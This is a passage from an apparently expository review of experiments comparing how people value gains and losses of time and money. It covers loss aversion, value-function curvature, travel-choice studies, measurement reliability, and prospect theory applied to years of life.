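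That pessimism can explain why people might be cautious about losing time without being especially loss averse. Global Network for Advanced Management reports that participants in these experiments took fewer risks with losses of time than with losses of money, as Leclerc and colleagues had found. It also reports that the differences between gains and losses that produce framing effects are more pronounced for time. This is hard to reconcile with a smaller λ, unless the differences lie in probability weighting or in attitudes to delay.

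Festjens and colleagues used similar methods a year later and found much more agreement between time and money. Risk preferences, curvature for gains, loss aversion and decision weighting were similar for both. Gao and colleagues describe the curves for gains as straight for both outcomes. Only the curves for losses differed. The curve was more concave for money than for time in the study with small amounts, and more concave for time in the study with large amounts. In each study, the more concave curve also varied more from person to person.

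For losses, "more concave" means that the pain added by each further loss shrinks more slowly, or even grows. Prospect theory's standard curve is convex for losses, so a "more concave" curve may just be less convex. The reversal concerns how the harm of losing time builds up, not λ, which measures how a loss compares with a gain.

Gao and colleagues object that certainty equivalents always compare a gamble with a sure amount, which may appeal to people simply because it is certain. This appeal would distort the curves for both time and money, but it would explain a difference between them only if it were stronger for one than for the other. They also object that students in a laboratory have no clear idea how they will use any time they save. This objection is harder to dismiss because it applies specifically to time.

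Diecidue (2020), in *Risking time is like risking money for the representative individual*, measured value functions for time and money in 131 participants and again found them very similar on average, although individuals' parameters for the two were almost uncorrelated. This supports the 2015 result but is not independent evidence, because Diecidue was one of that paper's four authors. Many economists who cite *Eliciting Prospect Theory When Consequences Are Measured in Time Units* have studied other questions, such as bargaining over waiting time and contests with time as the stake.

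### Learning the probabilities by sampling

In *Comparing attitudes toward time and toward money in experience-based decisions*, participants drew repeated samples from a gamble before judging it, and Kemel and Travers did not tell them the probabilities. In the first experiment, participants had to learn the possible outcomes and their frequencies from the samples. In the second, Kemel and Travers also revealed the possible outcomes after the sampling.

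Participants were again more optimistic about time than about money, and less sensitive to changes in probability when the outcome was time. Revealing the outcomes changed the shape of the value function but not how participants weighted probabilities. Because random samples can misrepresent a gamble, Kemel and Travers also repeated their estimates using the frequencies participants had observed instead of the true probabilities.

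The experiment cannot settle the dispute about loss aversion, because Kemel and Travers analysed it with rank-dependent utility, which includes probability weighting but has no reference point and therefore no λ. It does help with the dispute about weighting. Their largest money prize was €150, much less than the €1,200 in an earlier experiment, apparently Abdellaoui and Kemel's, so unusually large sums of money are unlikely to explain the whole difference in weighting.

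Two of the three remaining papers, both with Kemel as an author, report different weighting for time and money, while the third, with Diecidue as an author, reports similar weighting. Procedural details that each team reused across its experiments may contribute to the difference in results.

### Working time now or later

Abdellaoui, Gutierrez and Kemel (2018) studied delay instead of risk in *Temporal discounting of gains and losses of time*. In their experiment, mentioned earlier, choices shortened or lengthened the two four-hour sessions of a job. The participants were 101 students at HEC Paris, a business school, and the job was editing a bibliography for a fixed €400. The job was imaginary for about half of the students. In one question, participants chose between gaining two hours now and gaining three hours in six months. The options involved up to €300 or four hours, with delays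 of up to a year.

The researchers estimated an exponent for each side of the value function and a discount rate that measures impatience. A positive rate means that people care less about an outcome when it is further in the future.

| Outcome | Median exponent | Standard deviation of exponents | Median discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains of money | 0.986 | 0.01 | 0.342 |
| Gains of time | 0.987 | 0.20 | 0.525 |
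| Losses of time | 1.086 | 0.09 | 0.092 |

The median exponents for gains of money and time are almost identical, and both curves are nearly straight, but the exponents for time varied far more between participants. All but one participant had a slightly concave curve for money, while 49 of the 101 had a convex curve for gains of time, meaning they would prefer one gain of two hours to two separate gains of one hour, ignoring any delay.

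The exponent for losses of time is above 1, so sensitivity increases with the size of the loss. At the median, doubling a loss makes it about 2.12 times as bad. All but seven participants had an exponent above 1 on this side, and would rather lose an hour twice than two hours at once. Prospect theory's usual S shape implies the reverse. (Abdellaoui and colleagues call this curve convex because they apply the exponent to the size of the loss. Drawn as a value function, with losses below zero, it is concave.)

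The medians for gains may be similar partly because people were choosing between dates rather than gambling. The 2013 comparison of risk and delay also found a linear curve for gains of money over time, but a concave one under risk. Time and money could therefore still differ when people gamble.

The 2018 experiment gives no estimate of loss aversion for either outcome, because no question set a gain against a loss. The researchers also asked hypothetical questions about losses of money but left the answers out of the paper.

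Abdellaoui and colleagues checked whether participants used the intended reference point of four hours. Someone who counted from zero would see a session shortened to three hours as a loss of three hours, and one lengthened to five as a loss of five. They fitted a model with each reference point to the choices, and the four-hour model fitted better with every form of discounting they tried. This is some evidence that a contract can create a neutral point for time, at least when it states a duration clearly.

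### Stakes and units

Comparing money with time requires an estimate of what an hour is worth, and the 2014 experiment apparently compared one hour with as much as €1,200. The bibliography job paid €50 an hour, so €1,200 is equivalent to 24 hours of work. Since value functions look straighter over small stakes, money could appear more concave than time even if people valued every hour at €50.

For example, take an exponential value function for money,

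u(x) = (1 − e^(−0.0005x)) / 0.0005, with x in euros,

and give an even chance a weight of 0.5. An even chance of €1,200 or nothing is worth about €511 for certain, or 43 percent of the prize. If the same person converts an hour into €50, an even chance of 60 minutes or nothing is worth 29.8 minutes, or almost 50 percent. An experimenter would report a less concave value function for time, though the person has only one value function. A power function would not produce this effect.

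When Festjens and colleagues compared small amounts of money with small amounts of time, and large with large, the differences in curvature for gains and in loss aversion disappeared. Unequal stakes are therefore a plausible explanation for both 2014 findings, but not a decisive one, because classifying amounts as "small" or "large" still requires a judgement about how many euros match an hour.

The problem of units described earlier also affects loss aversion, and the 2018 exponents give an idea of how serious it could be for time. The median exponents for losses and gains of time differ by 0.099. If the same exponents held in gambles, a λ of 1.5 in minutes would become 1.5 × 60^0.099, or about 2.25, in hours. A researcher who compared these figures with a λ of 2 for money would find less loss aversion for time when using minutes and more when using hours, so neither conclusion would mean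 much.

### Real and hypothetical payoffs

Participants in the 2014 experiment could actually leave early or stay late, but the money was apparently hypothetical. Two later experiments suggest that it matters little whether the stakes are real. In Kemel and Travers's experiment, real incentives only reduced errors. In 2018, Abdellaoui and colleagues randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group made purely hypothetical choices, while each person in the other had a 5 percent chance of having one of their choices carried out. The two groups' average answers did not differ significantly.

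A 5 percent chance is a weak incentive, though, and with about 50 people in each group a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Neither experiment compared real with imaginary losses of money, the comparison that matters most for λ. An imaginary loss of money probably weighs less than a real one. If so, the 2014 experiment probably underestimated λ for money, and real losses would have widened the gap with time. Hypothetical payoffs are therefore unlikely to explain the smaller loss aversion that Abdellaoui and Kemel found for time.

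### Slack

Festjens and colleagues use slack, or how much of a resource people feel they have to spare, to explain why the difference between the loss curves for time and money reversed as the stakes changed. A student can lose a quarter of an hour without giving anything up, but losing an afternoon means missing a class, work or time with friends. Once the slack is gone, each further hour lost matters more. People may run out of spare money at a different point, so the two curves need not bend in the same places.

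Slack could also affect loss aversion. Staying an extra hour is a bigger loss for someone with an exam the next morning than for someone with a free evening, so two groups of students might give different values of λ for time only because one was busier. To test this directly, an experimenter would have to vary how busy the participants were.

In 2018, Abdellaoui and colleagues tried to hold participants' spare time constant. They excluded final-year students, whose lives might change within the year, and avoided dates in holidays or exam periods. Participants' curves for time still varied much more than their curves for money. Students with similar timetables evidently did not value an hour similarly, though students with the same timetable can still differ in how much spare time they feel they have.

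Of the 101 participants in 2018, 55 had a negative discount rate for losses of time, meaning they preferred to get the extra work over with, even if it took some additional minutes. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted to avoid procrastinating. This result counts against one simple version of the explanation. Zauberman and Lynch had earlier found that people expect to have more slack in the future, especially in time, which should make them prefer to postpone such losses.

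### Fungibility

The two full measurements found λ for time to be smaller than for money or about the same, although time's lower fungibility should make it larger. A resource is fungible if any unit of it can replace any other, and time is less fungible than money because people can't store it or easily make up for losing it. This should make losses of time worse and many gains less useful, both of which would raise λ. If low fungibility matters here, something else must offset it. In *Spending time vs money*, Okada and Hoch (2004) found one possible offset, which is that people accommodate a bad outcome more easily when they have spent time on it rather than money, because they can adjust their idea of what the time was worth. This would give them less reason to fear losing time. Participants were also willing to spend more time on options with higher risks and higher returns.

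*Probability weighting in different domains* (Krawczyk, 2015) compared money with consumption vouchers, which people can use for fewer things, in an experiment with more than 500 participants and real rewards. When the stakes were high, people weighted the probability of winning money almost correctly. Fungibility, stakes and the emotions attached to the reward all affected the weights. The experiment did not include time as a reward, but the result suggests that people may be less sensitive to the probability of saving time because time is hard to exchange rather than because it is time.

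Festjens and Janiszewski, in *The Value of Time*, argue that low fungibility also changes the shape of the value function. A few minutes are too short to put to other use, so the value per minute should rise as a gain of time grows, until the gain is long enough to be useful. After that, sensitivity should diminish as it does for money. They predict the same pattern for losses. The curvature would therefore reverse at the reference point and once on each side of it, a shape that the economist Harry Markowitz proposed for money in 1952.

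They tested this without gambles, by asking people whether they preferred a single large gain or loss to several smaller ones. With an exponent of 0.88, three separate savings of 10 minutes are worth about 22.8 in total, more than the 19.9 of a single 30-minute saving. With an exponent of 1.2, the single saving is worth more, at 59.2 against 47.5. In a pilot study, 64 of 105 people preferred to save 30 minutes on one task rather than 10 minutes on each of three. For losses, 70 of 105 preferred to spread them over three tasks. Both majorities chose as if sensitivity increased with the amount.

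Another experiment used a scenario in which visitors to an amusement park expected a 10-minute walk to a ride and a 10-minute queue. Participants said whether they would be happier to skip the queue or to save five minutes on each part. They again tended to prefer small gains of time in one piece and small losses of time in several. People preferred the opposite for small amounts of money and for larger amounts of time.

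These results conflict with the 2015 measurements under risk, although Festjens worked on both. If people become more sensitive as small losses of time grow, and less so for money, the curve for small losses should be more concave for time, but Festjens and colleagues found it more concave for money. The results may differ because preferences about guaranteed outcomes don't carry over to gambles, or because a "small" loss in one experiment could be a large one in the other.

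If the curve changes direction at some amount of time, no single exponent can describe it. Fitting one to gains ranging from a few minutes to a few hours could give a value near 1, like the 2018 median for time, even if the person's value function is far from straight.

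## Choices about travel and everyday time

When an experiment uses separate gambles for time and money, the experimenter has to decide how many euros match an hour. Questions about travel avoid this because each option has both a duration and a price. People's choices then reveal what they think a minute is worth. Commuters also know what they would do with the time saved by a shorter trip, and their usual trip is a natural reference point. But the trips are hypothetical, since researchers can't easily lengthen or shorten a participant's commute.

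### Time and money in the same choice

Gao and colleagues interviewed 517 commuters at transport hubs and vehicle offices in Shanghai. They first asked about each person's usual commute, including how long it took and what it cost. Each person then used a tablet to make eight choices between that commute and another way of getting to work, for a total of 4,136 choices. A driver might read that a new road charge had made driving more expensive and that a new bus line had opened. The options differed in price, crowding and travel time, and the tablet showed several possible travel times with their probabilities. Average travel times ranged from 30 percent shorter to 60 percent longer than the usual commute.

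Gao and colleagues used a person's usual commute as the reference point, so a 50-minute trip counted as a 10-minute loss for someone whose commute normally took 40 minutes. They fitted power functions to gains and losses of time and money, and also estimated loss aversion and probability weighting.

| Outcome | Mean exponent | Effect on value of doubling the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gains of time | 1.651 | × 3.14 |
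| Losses of time | 1.303 | × 2.47 |
| Gains of money | 0.422 | × 1.34 |
| Losses of money | 0.542 | × 1.46 |

Sensitivity to money diminished much faster than Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88 implies. Sensitivity to time increased for both gains and losses. When Gao and colleagues estimated exponents for each commuter, more than 99 percent were above 1 for time, and all were below 1 for money. This is weaker evidence of agreement among commuters than it looks, because eight choices reveal little about one person and the individual estimates depend heavily on the group's. The fitted distribution for gains of time, with a standard deviation of 0.632, puts about 12 percent of commuters below 1.

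The model used a single loss-aversion coefficient for time and money, estimated at 2.315, so it can't show which loss people mind more. Sharing a coefficient doesn't imply equal loss aversion either, because the exponents differ. At the average estimates, with time in minutes, losing 5 minutes weighs about 1.3 times as much as gaining 5. Losses and gains weigh the same at about 11 minutes, and losing 20 minutes weighs only 0.8 times as much as gaining 20. That reversal is hard to believe for people who have to be at work on time, and it may come from the assumed formula.

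The design also tied gains and losses to particular ways of travelling. In every question, driving cost drivers 5 to 40 yuan more, but its average duration stayed the same, so they could save time only by giving up the car. A driver who would never give up the car would seem insensitive to the size of the charge, which could make the curve for money losses look more bent than it is. The model should limit this distortion because it allowed for habit, the average appeal of each kind of transport, and differences in how much people like public transport.

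### Why minutes may be worth more together

Gao and colleagues attribute the increasing sensitivity to how people use time. Ten minutes saved on each of seven days are hard to use, but 70 minutes saved on one day leave room for a new activity. Their explanation for losses resembles the idea of slack, since people can absorb a short delay more easily than a long one. They also suggest that people work faster once they get into a task, so they get more done in the later minutes of a long block.

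With an exponent of 1.651, saving 70 minutes at once would be worth about three and a half times as much as seven separate savings of 10 minutes. But this goes far beyond the data, since the fastest trip offered to someone with a 40-minute commute saved about 12 minutes on average. The value of extra time presumably stops accelerating at some point.

The double-kinked value function that Festjens and Janiszewski proposed for time has such a point. Its "kinks" are places where the curve changes from steepening to flattening, rather than sharp corners. In the published version of their work, which reports ten studies, the curve is also flat around the reference point, where people are indifferent to very small gains and losses. Sensitivity starts to diminish only when people find it hard to imagine what they would do with more time. If the curve is flat near the reference point, Köbberling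 and Wakker's index cannot measure loss aversion for time, because it would divide zero by zero.

Markowitz had supported the original curve for money with a thought experiment in which readers chose between a sure amount and a 10 percent chance of ten times as much. He expected most people to gamble when the sure amount was 10 cents and to take the sure amount when it was a million dollars. He expected the reverse for losses. Festjens and Janiszewski suggest that the range of increasing sensitivity is narrow for money, which people can save up, and wider for time.

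An early version of their paper describes everyday scenarios where people chose between one large change and several smaller ones. At a petrol station, 79 percent preferred saving two minutes on filling the tank to saving one minute on filling it and one on starting the transaction. For a discount, 71 percent preferred 10 cents off each of ten gallons to a single dollar off. In another scenario, 71 percent wanted a rush-hour delay spread over the whole drive, but 72 percent preferred one $3 toll to three $1 tolls. These preferences fit increasing sensitivity to time and diminishing sensitivity to money.

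The answers to some of the scenarios have a simpler explanation. In the amusement park described earlier, the single saving removed the whole queue, and the split loss added less queueing than the single loss. People who dislike queueing more than walking would give the answers that Festjens and Janiszewski predicted, whatever the shape of their value function. The same explanation applies to a supermarket scenario, in which the single change always affected the checkout and the split change affected the service counters.

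The comparison of small and large gains has a different flaw. Travellers could save an hour in each direction of a holiday trip, two hours on the way out, or two hours on the way back. Two of these three options kept the saving in one piece, so people choosing at random would have picked a single saving 67 percent of the time. In the study, 60 percent did, and Festjens and Janiszewski compared that figure with 50 percent rather than 67. When the total saving was 12 hours, only 31 percent wanted it in one piece. People therefore clearly preferred to split the large gain, but they showed no clear preference for keeping the small one whole. A scenario about cooking gave similar results, with 66 percent choosing a single saving when the total was 10 minutes and 40 percent when it was two hours. Two hours counted as a small saving on the holiday and a large one in the kitchen, so the point at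 which sensitivity starts to diminish can't be a fixed number of minutes.

The best of these tests concerned delays on a commute with two bus rides. When the total delay was 10 minutes, 59 percent preferred to split it between the rides, but when it was 40 minutes, 61 percent preferred to have it all on one. Both options added time on a bus, so a dislike of queues doesn't explain the change. The majorities are modest, but they support a curve for losses that first steepens and then flattens.

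### Loss aversion for time and cost

De Borger and Fosgerau (2008), in *Discrete choices and the trade-off between money and time*, estimated loss aversion separately for time and money. Their data came from 2,131 Danish drivers, who each described a recent trip and together made 16,559 choices between versions of their trips. The versions differed only in duration and cost, so a preference for one kind of transport could not affect the choices.

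The drivers faced four kinds of choice. In the table, w is the value of an hour when both time and money are gains, and λₜ and λ꜀ are the loss-aversion coefficients for time and cost. The formulas assume the value functions are linear on each side of the reference point.

| Choice | Implied value of an hour | Median (kroner) |
|---|---|---|
| The usual trip, or a faster and more expensive one | w / λ꜀ | 8.7 |
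| A faster trip, or a cheaper one | w | 14.6 |
| A slower trip, or a more expensive one | w × λₜ / λ꜀ | 24.9 |
| The usual trip, or a slower and cheaper one | w × λₜ | 38.4 |

Drivers wanted more than four times as much money to accept a longer trip as they would pay for a shorter one. Dividing the last median by the first gives λₜ × λ꜀, or about 4.4, and dividing the third by the second gives λₜ / λ꜀, or about 1.7. Solving for the two gives a λₜ of about 2.7 for time and a λ꜀ of about 1.6 for money, which match the fitted model. According to the formulas, the product of the first and last medians should also equal the product of the middle two. The products are close, at 334 and 364, and a model with four unrelated values fitted the choices barely better.

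These drivers were more averse to losing time than to losing money, whereas the laboratory measurements found loss aversion for time to be smaller than for money or about the same. The size of the difference depends on the formula. When De Borger and Fosgerau allowed the value functions to curve, the model fitted much better and the loss-aversion estimates fell. If the exponent for time is 1, the estimates are about 1.9 for time and 1.35 for money.

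Hjorth (2011), in *Essays in Transport Economics*, also reports more loss aversion for travel time than for cost. Loss aversion rose with age for time and fell with education. People were more loss averse when the reference point was a trip they had recently made than when it was a similar trip by another kind of transport, especially one they rarely used. This may help explain the laboratory results, because a session length announced by an experimenter is a weaker reference point than a familiar journey.

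Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Using prospect theory to investigate the low marginal value of travel time*, Hjorth and Fosgerau (2012) analysed Norwegian choices that were also based on recent trips, and found much less loss aversion. For short car trips, their simpler model implies a λ of 1.13 for time and 1.11 for cost. Across five kinds of trip, λ ranged from 1.06 to 1.20 for time and from 0.99 to 1.35 for cost, and neither was consistently larger. The travel evidence therefore doesn't settle whether people are generally more averse to losing time than money.

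### Which curve bends?

Travel surveys often find that people will pay more per minute for a large time saving than for a small one. This is a problem for governments that use such values to assess new roads, because a project's benefits would depend on whether they assessed it whole or in stages. Either increasing sensitivity to time or diminishing sensitivity to money would explain the pattern. If each extra krone feels like a smaller loss than the one before, a driver will pay more than twice as much to save twice the time, even if every minute has the same value.

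The Danish data can't separate these explanations, because in every choice one option had the usual duration and one had the usual cost. They show only that the exponent for cost was about 0.70 times the exponent for time. For example, the exponents could be 0.7 for cost and 1 for time, or 1 for cost and 1.43 for time.

The Norwegian survey added a question in which both options differed from the usual duration. Someone with a 20-minute trip might choose between a trip 4 minutes longer that cost more and one 8 minutes longer at the usual price. If people become more sensitive to lost time as the loss grows, avoiding the second 4 minutes should be worth more to them than avoiding the first. Hjorth and Fosgerau found exponents for time between 1.02 and 1.13, mostly indistinguishable from 1, which would be a straight line, and exponents for cost between 0.77 and 0.95. The higher value per minute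 therefore came mainly from the curve for money.

This conflicts with the exponents of 1.651 and 1.303 in Shanghai. It doesn't fit the double-kinked function well either, since the curve for time was nearly straight both on short trips, where the changes averaged about 5 minutes, and on longer ones, where they averaged more than half an hour. However, each Norwegian traveller answered only one of the questions that separate the two curves, and a double-kinked curve could still produce an exponent near 1.

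The Shanghai estimates depend on more assumptions, because price, crowding, transport and the spread of travel times all varied at once. Their probability-weighting parameter, 1.42, implies that people treat a 10 percent chance as if it were about 4 percent, whereas people usually overweight small chances. Its standard error is 0.41, so it is also compatible with no distortion. Hjorth found that travellers gave too much weight to the best and worst possible travel times. If the Shanghai model misrepresents how commuters weighted probabilities, its exponents for time may be wrong too.

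The shape of the curves may not matter for some purposes. Significance's *Value of Travel Time in the Netherlands 2022* (2023) left out the effects of gains, losses and their size because including them barely changed the estimated value of time. Travellers may still weigh gains and losses differently, since low values for gains and high values for losses can cancel out in the average.

### Answers without consequences

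The Danish drivers chose between hypothetical trips. De Borger and Fosgerau cite work by Small and colleagues suggesting that people value time substantially more in real travel decisions than in hypothetical ones. This gap would bias λ, which compares losses with gains, only if it affected losses and gains to different degrees. Laboratory experiments with real gains and losses of time can check whether it does.

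The Danish survey included a check on how carefully people answered. Each driver also chose between two trips, one of which was both faster and cheaper, and in 11.5 percent of the answers they picked the worse trip. The share was 4.3 percent when the better trip was the driver's usual one and 17.0 percent when the worse trip was. Loss aversion could explain the difference, because a loss is harder to overlook than a gain of the same size, but so could a habit of picking the familiar trip without reading closely.

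Habit is a less convincing explanation when neither option was exactly the usual trip. Drivers choosing between a faster trip at the usual price and a more expensive trip of the usual length made the wrong choice 16.3 percent of the time. The error rate was only 8.5 percent when they chose between a cheaper trip of the usual length and a slower trip at the usual price. They noticed a loss of time more reliably than a gain, as the larger λ for time predicts.

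## Whether one person's parameters carry over between domains

The comparisons so far mostly concern averages. They can show that people in general are about as loss averse with time as with money, but not whether someone who particularly hates losing money also particularly hates losing time. To find that out, researchers measure the same people in both domains and correlate the two sets of estimates. A correlation of 1 means a person's estimate in one domain perfectly predicts their estimate in the other, and 0 means it doesn't help predict it.

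Although the average parameters for time and money were similar, Diecidue found near-zero correlations between the two sets of parameters among 131 participants. In the seminar talk, Diecidue concluded that individuals process the two resources differently.

If a sample of 131 people shows a correlation of zero, the true correlation between their estimates is unlikely to be above about 0.17. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to have hidden a strong relationship. Errors in the estimates could still have hidden one, because an estimate of someone's loss aversion reflects their slips and guesses as well as their preferences.

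### Risky and delayed money

In 2013, Abdellaoui and colleagues compared risky and delayed money and reported a correlation between the two settings for each parameter. Because both settings involved money, the study did not test whether a person's parameters carry over from one kind of outcome to another.

| Parameter | Correlation in Rotterdam (65 people) | Correlation in Paris (50 people) |
|---|---|---|
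| Curvature for gains | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| Curvature for losses | −0.12 | 0.05 |
| Loss aversion | 0.16 | 0.18 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, and Abdellaoui and colleagues describe both curvature and loss aversion as uncorrelated between the two settings. That seems fair for curvature, where the correlations are close to zero and differ in sign, but it is too strong for loss aversion. Both loss-aversion correlations are positive, and combining them gives about 0.17, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.02 to 0.34. If the true correlation had been 0.3, the Rotterdam experiment would have had about a 68 percent chance of detecting it, and the smaller Paris experiment about 56 percent.

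Participants in Paris also hardly differed in their loss aversion for delayed money. The middle half had a λ between 0.98 and 1.32, compared with 1.67 to 4.46 for gambles. When people's values are this close, small errors can change their order.

Even for delayed money alone, λ depended on the question. It was higher when the gain came immediately and the loss six months later than when the loss came first. A single λ for a person's attitude to delayed money therefore averages somewhat different answers, which makes it a poor basis for predicting that person's behaviour in other domains.

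Carelessness doesn't seem to have been the main problem. When Abdellaoui and colleagues repeated a choice from partway through a bisection, participants picked the same option 88 percent of the time in Rotterdam and 97 percent in Paris. But random answers would match half the time, and an estimate of λ depends on many answers, so it can be much less reliable than any one of them.

Gächter's strong correlation between loss aversion with and without risk suggests, by contrast, that loss aversion does carry over. Abdellaoui and colleagues note that Gächter's team had to make several simplifying assumptions, including straight value functions. The last assumption could raise the correlation. If a person's value function is curved, the analysis may count the curvature as loss aversion in both tasks, making the two estimates agree more than they should.

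### How measurement error hides a correlation

Random errors largely cancel out in an average, but they weaken a correlation, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. Its size depends on how reliable the two measures are. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's estimates that comes from real differences between them, and researchers often estimate it by measuring the same people twice and correlating the results. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated,

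observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2).

Suppose the true correlation between people's loss aversion for money and for time is 0.6. If both measures have a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation between the estimates is 0.3. If both have a reliability of 0.25, it is 0.15.

According to *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, earlier studies that measured loss aversion twice found reliabilities (correlations between the two measurements) from about 0.25 to 0.61. If both of Abdellaoui and colleagues' measures had a reliability of 0.25, their combined correlation of 0.17 would imply a true correlation of 0.68. With a reliability of 0.61, it would imply 0.28. The data are therefore consistent with loss aversion carrying over well between domains or hardly at all.

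But in the same paper's own gambling task, the reliability of the parameters ranged from good to excellent, and reached 0.78 for risk aversion. The researchers suggest this may be because they adjusted the offers to each person's indifference point. Bisection does something similar, so the estimates in Rotterdam and Paris may have been more reliable than those in the earlier studies.

Attenuation, the weakening of correlations by measurement error, complicates Diecidue's conclusion. Even if each person had exactly the same value function for time as for money, poor measurements could produce similar averages and weak correlations. But for a true correlation of 1 to appear as one below 0.17, the typical reliability of the measurements would also have to be below 0.17, meaning that more than 83% of the measured variation between people was error. Some real difference within individuals is more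 plausible, though it may be much smaller than "near-zero correlations" suggests.

### Money and medical treatment

To correct for attenuation, researchers need to measure the same people twice in both domains. Xu, Dan and colleagues (2024) did this for money and medical treatment in *Quantitative vs. Qualitative Outcomes*. They recruited 429 people online in spring 2020, and 272 of them took part again about nine months later. Each session had 98 hypothetical choices, half about money and half about medicine.

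In the monetary choices, participants could take $500 for certain or gamble on a prize of up to $2,500. In the medical choices, they imagined that a car accident had paralysed their legs. They could choose a conservative treatment that was certain to bring a slight improvement, or an experimental one that might have no effect or might bring an improvement, up to full recovery. Half of the gambles had a known chance of success of 25, 50 or 75 percent.

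Xu and colleagues measured each person's willingness to take risks by counting how often the person chose the gamble when the chances were known, and also by fitting a curve with an exponent α. Improvements in health have no natural unit, so the model used the rank of each outcome (1 for a slight improvement, 4 for recovery) and ranked the sums of money the same way. The model also had no probability weighting, so α combines curvature with any distortion of the probabilities and isn't comparable to the exponents in earlier sections.

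| | Share of gambles chosen | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| Money with medicine, first session | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Money with medicine, second session | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Money, first session with second | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Medicine, first session with second | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Money with medicine, corrected, first session | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Money with medicine, corrected, second session | 0.62 | 0.83 |

The last two rows come from applying the attenuation formula in reverse. For α, the square root of 0.51 × 0.39 is about 0.45, and dividing 0.24 and 0.37 by it gives 0.54 and 0.83. The corrected values for the share of gambles chosen differ less between sessions, at 0.64 and 0.62. One reason may be that the model can't fit people who never gamble. In the first session, Xu and colleagues had to exclude 53 people from the money model and 17 from the medicine model for this reason, and these were the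 most cautious participants.

Taken at face value, the corrected figures mean that people's willingness to take risks carries over fairly well from money to medicine, and that much of the apparent inconsistency is measurement error. But the correction assumes that people's real attitudes didn't change in nine months. If they did, the correlations over time are too low as measures of reliability, and the corrected figures are too high. The first session took place at the start of the covid-19 pandemic, so a real change in attitudes to medical risk is easy to imagine. (The formula is also meant for ordinary correlations, while Xu and colleagues reported rank correlations. This probably matters less.)

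The correction also assumes that errors in the two domains are unrelated, but participants answered both kinds of question in one sitting, on similar screens. Someone who was tired that day, or had fallen into a habit of picking the sure option, would look cautious about both money and medicine.

The remaining half of the gambles provides a check. In these, a grey bar covered part of the picture showing the chances, so participants knew them only roughly. The fitted measure of people's dislike of this ambiguity had correlations of 0.34 and 0.24 between money and medicine, and correlations over time of only 0.18 for money and 0.27 for medicine. The corrected correlation for the first session would be about 1.5, which is impossible, so at least one assumption must be wrong for ambiguity. The same problem may affect the figures for risk to a lesser degree. Since both problems push the result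 upwards, 0.54 to 0.83 is more likely to be too high than too low.

Xu and colleagues reported correlations between the domains only within the same session. Correlating each person's monetary choices in the first session with their medical choices in the second would remove passing moods from the comparison. The experiment also had no losses, so it did not test whether loss aversion carries over.

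### Why one person's loss aversion is hard to estimate

Researchers can test an estimation method by parameter recovery. They simulate choices using known parameters, fit the model to those choices, and check whether the estimates match the original parameters. *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains*, a reply to a 2020 paper by André and de Langhe, reports that λ has the worst recovery of any parameter in prospect theory.

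The problem is especially clear in a common task where people accept or reject gambles that can end in a gain or a loss. A person may reject many gambles because losses weigh heavily or because of a general tendency to say no. Suppose one person has a λ of 2 and no such tendency, while another has a λ of 1.5 but accepts a gamble only if it is worth at least €2.50 to them. Assume both have value functions that are linear for gains and for losses, and give each outcome a weight of one half.

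| Possible gain | Largest loss accepted with λ = 2 | Largest loss accepted with λ = 1.5 and a tendency to say no |
|---|---|---|
| €10 | €5.00 | €3.30 |
| €20 | €10.00 | €10.00 |
| €40 | €20.00 | €23.30 |

The two people agree on gambles with a gain of €20 and differ by only a few euros on the others. If their answers were slightly noisy, an experimenter could easily mistake one for the other. In the simulations described in the reply, estimates of λ and of the tendency to accept or reject were highly correlated, and the method recovered neither parameter well.

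Earlier experiments had found that people's λ could fall to 1 or lower depending on the range of gains and losses they saw. When André and de Langhe re-estimated λ using only gambles that every group had seen, the differences were no longer significant, but the groups still accepted those gambles at very different rates. According to the reply, the λ estimates didn't show this difference because a small set of similar gambles isn't enough to estimate λ. A comparison between money and time could fail to detect a real difference for the same reason.

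Changing the questions can also lower a correlation, even when the type of outcome stays the same. Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis (2023), in *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, examined 11 models of how people choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. When they fitted a model to different sets of questions answered by the same person, the parameters generally correlated only weakly. These models measure impatience rather than loss aversion, but the finding matters for any comparison between domains because switching from euros to minutes also requires changing the questions. A low correlation between money and time is stronger evidence of a difference between domains if parameters from two sets of questions about money correlate well.

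### Years of life

Health offers another test of whether the average parameters are the same across outcomes. Attema, Brouwer and L'haridon (2013), in *Prospect theory in the health domain*, were the first to measure the value function, a decision weight and loss aversion together for health. They asked business students in Rotterdam to imagine having 30 more years to live in full health, and then to choose between drugs that would lengthen or shorten this time by up to 20 years. They used the three-step method described earlier, with even chances in every gamble.

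Among the 73 students analyzed, the median λ was 1.18, lower than is usual for money, and 60 percent were loss averse. The value function was almost linear for gains but concave instead of convex for losses, so each further year lost hurt more than the one before.

Impatience could produce such a curve. Someone with 30 years left who loses one year loses the thirtieth. Losing 20 years also takes away the eleventh, which is much closer and may matter more. But as Attema and colleagues point out, impatience should bend the curve for gains even more, and that curve was nearly straight. They also suggest that losing 20 of 30 years may resemble financial ruin, since people seem to become more sensitive to losses of money as ruin approaches.

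The low λ is of limited use because the λ implied by the students' answers changed with the size of the gain. When the possible gain was 3.85 years, the median student would risk losing up to 3.05 years. When it was 8.5 years, the median student would risk only 3.95. With a linear value function and equal decision weights, these answers imply a λ of 1.26 and 2.15 respectively. Attema and colleagues suspect that some students had a maximum number of years they were prepared to risk. No single λ can describe such a person. In the fitted model, the concave curve for losses also accounts for part of the students' reluctance.

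Five years later, a different method gave a much higher estimate. In *A QALY loss is a QALY loss is a QALY loss*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2018) tested whether loss aversion for years of life depends on how healthy those years are. A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is a year of life weighted by its quality. The 104 students in the study imagined living until 70 in four states of health in turn. These ranged from perfect health to a state with severe pain, which the Dutch public values at 0.46 on a scale where perfect health is 1. Lipman and colleagues measured the value function for each state separately, without assuming a formula for its shape.

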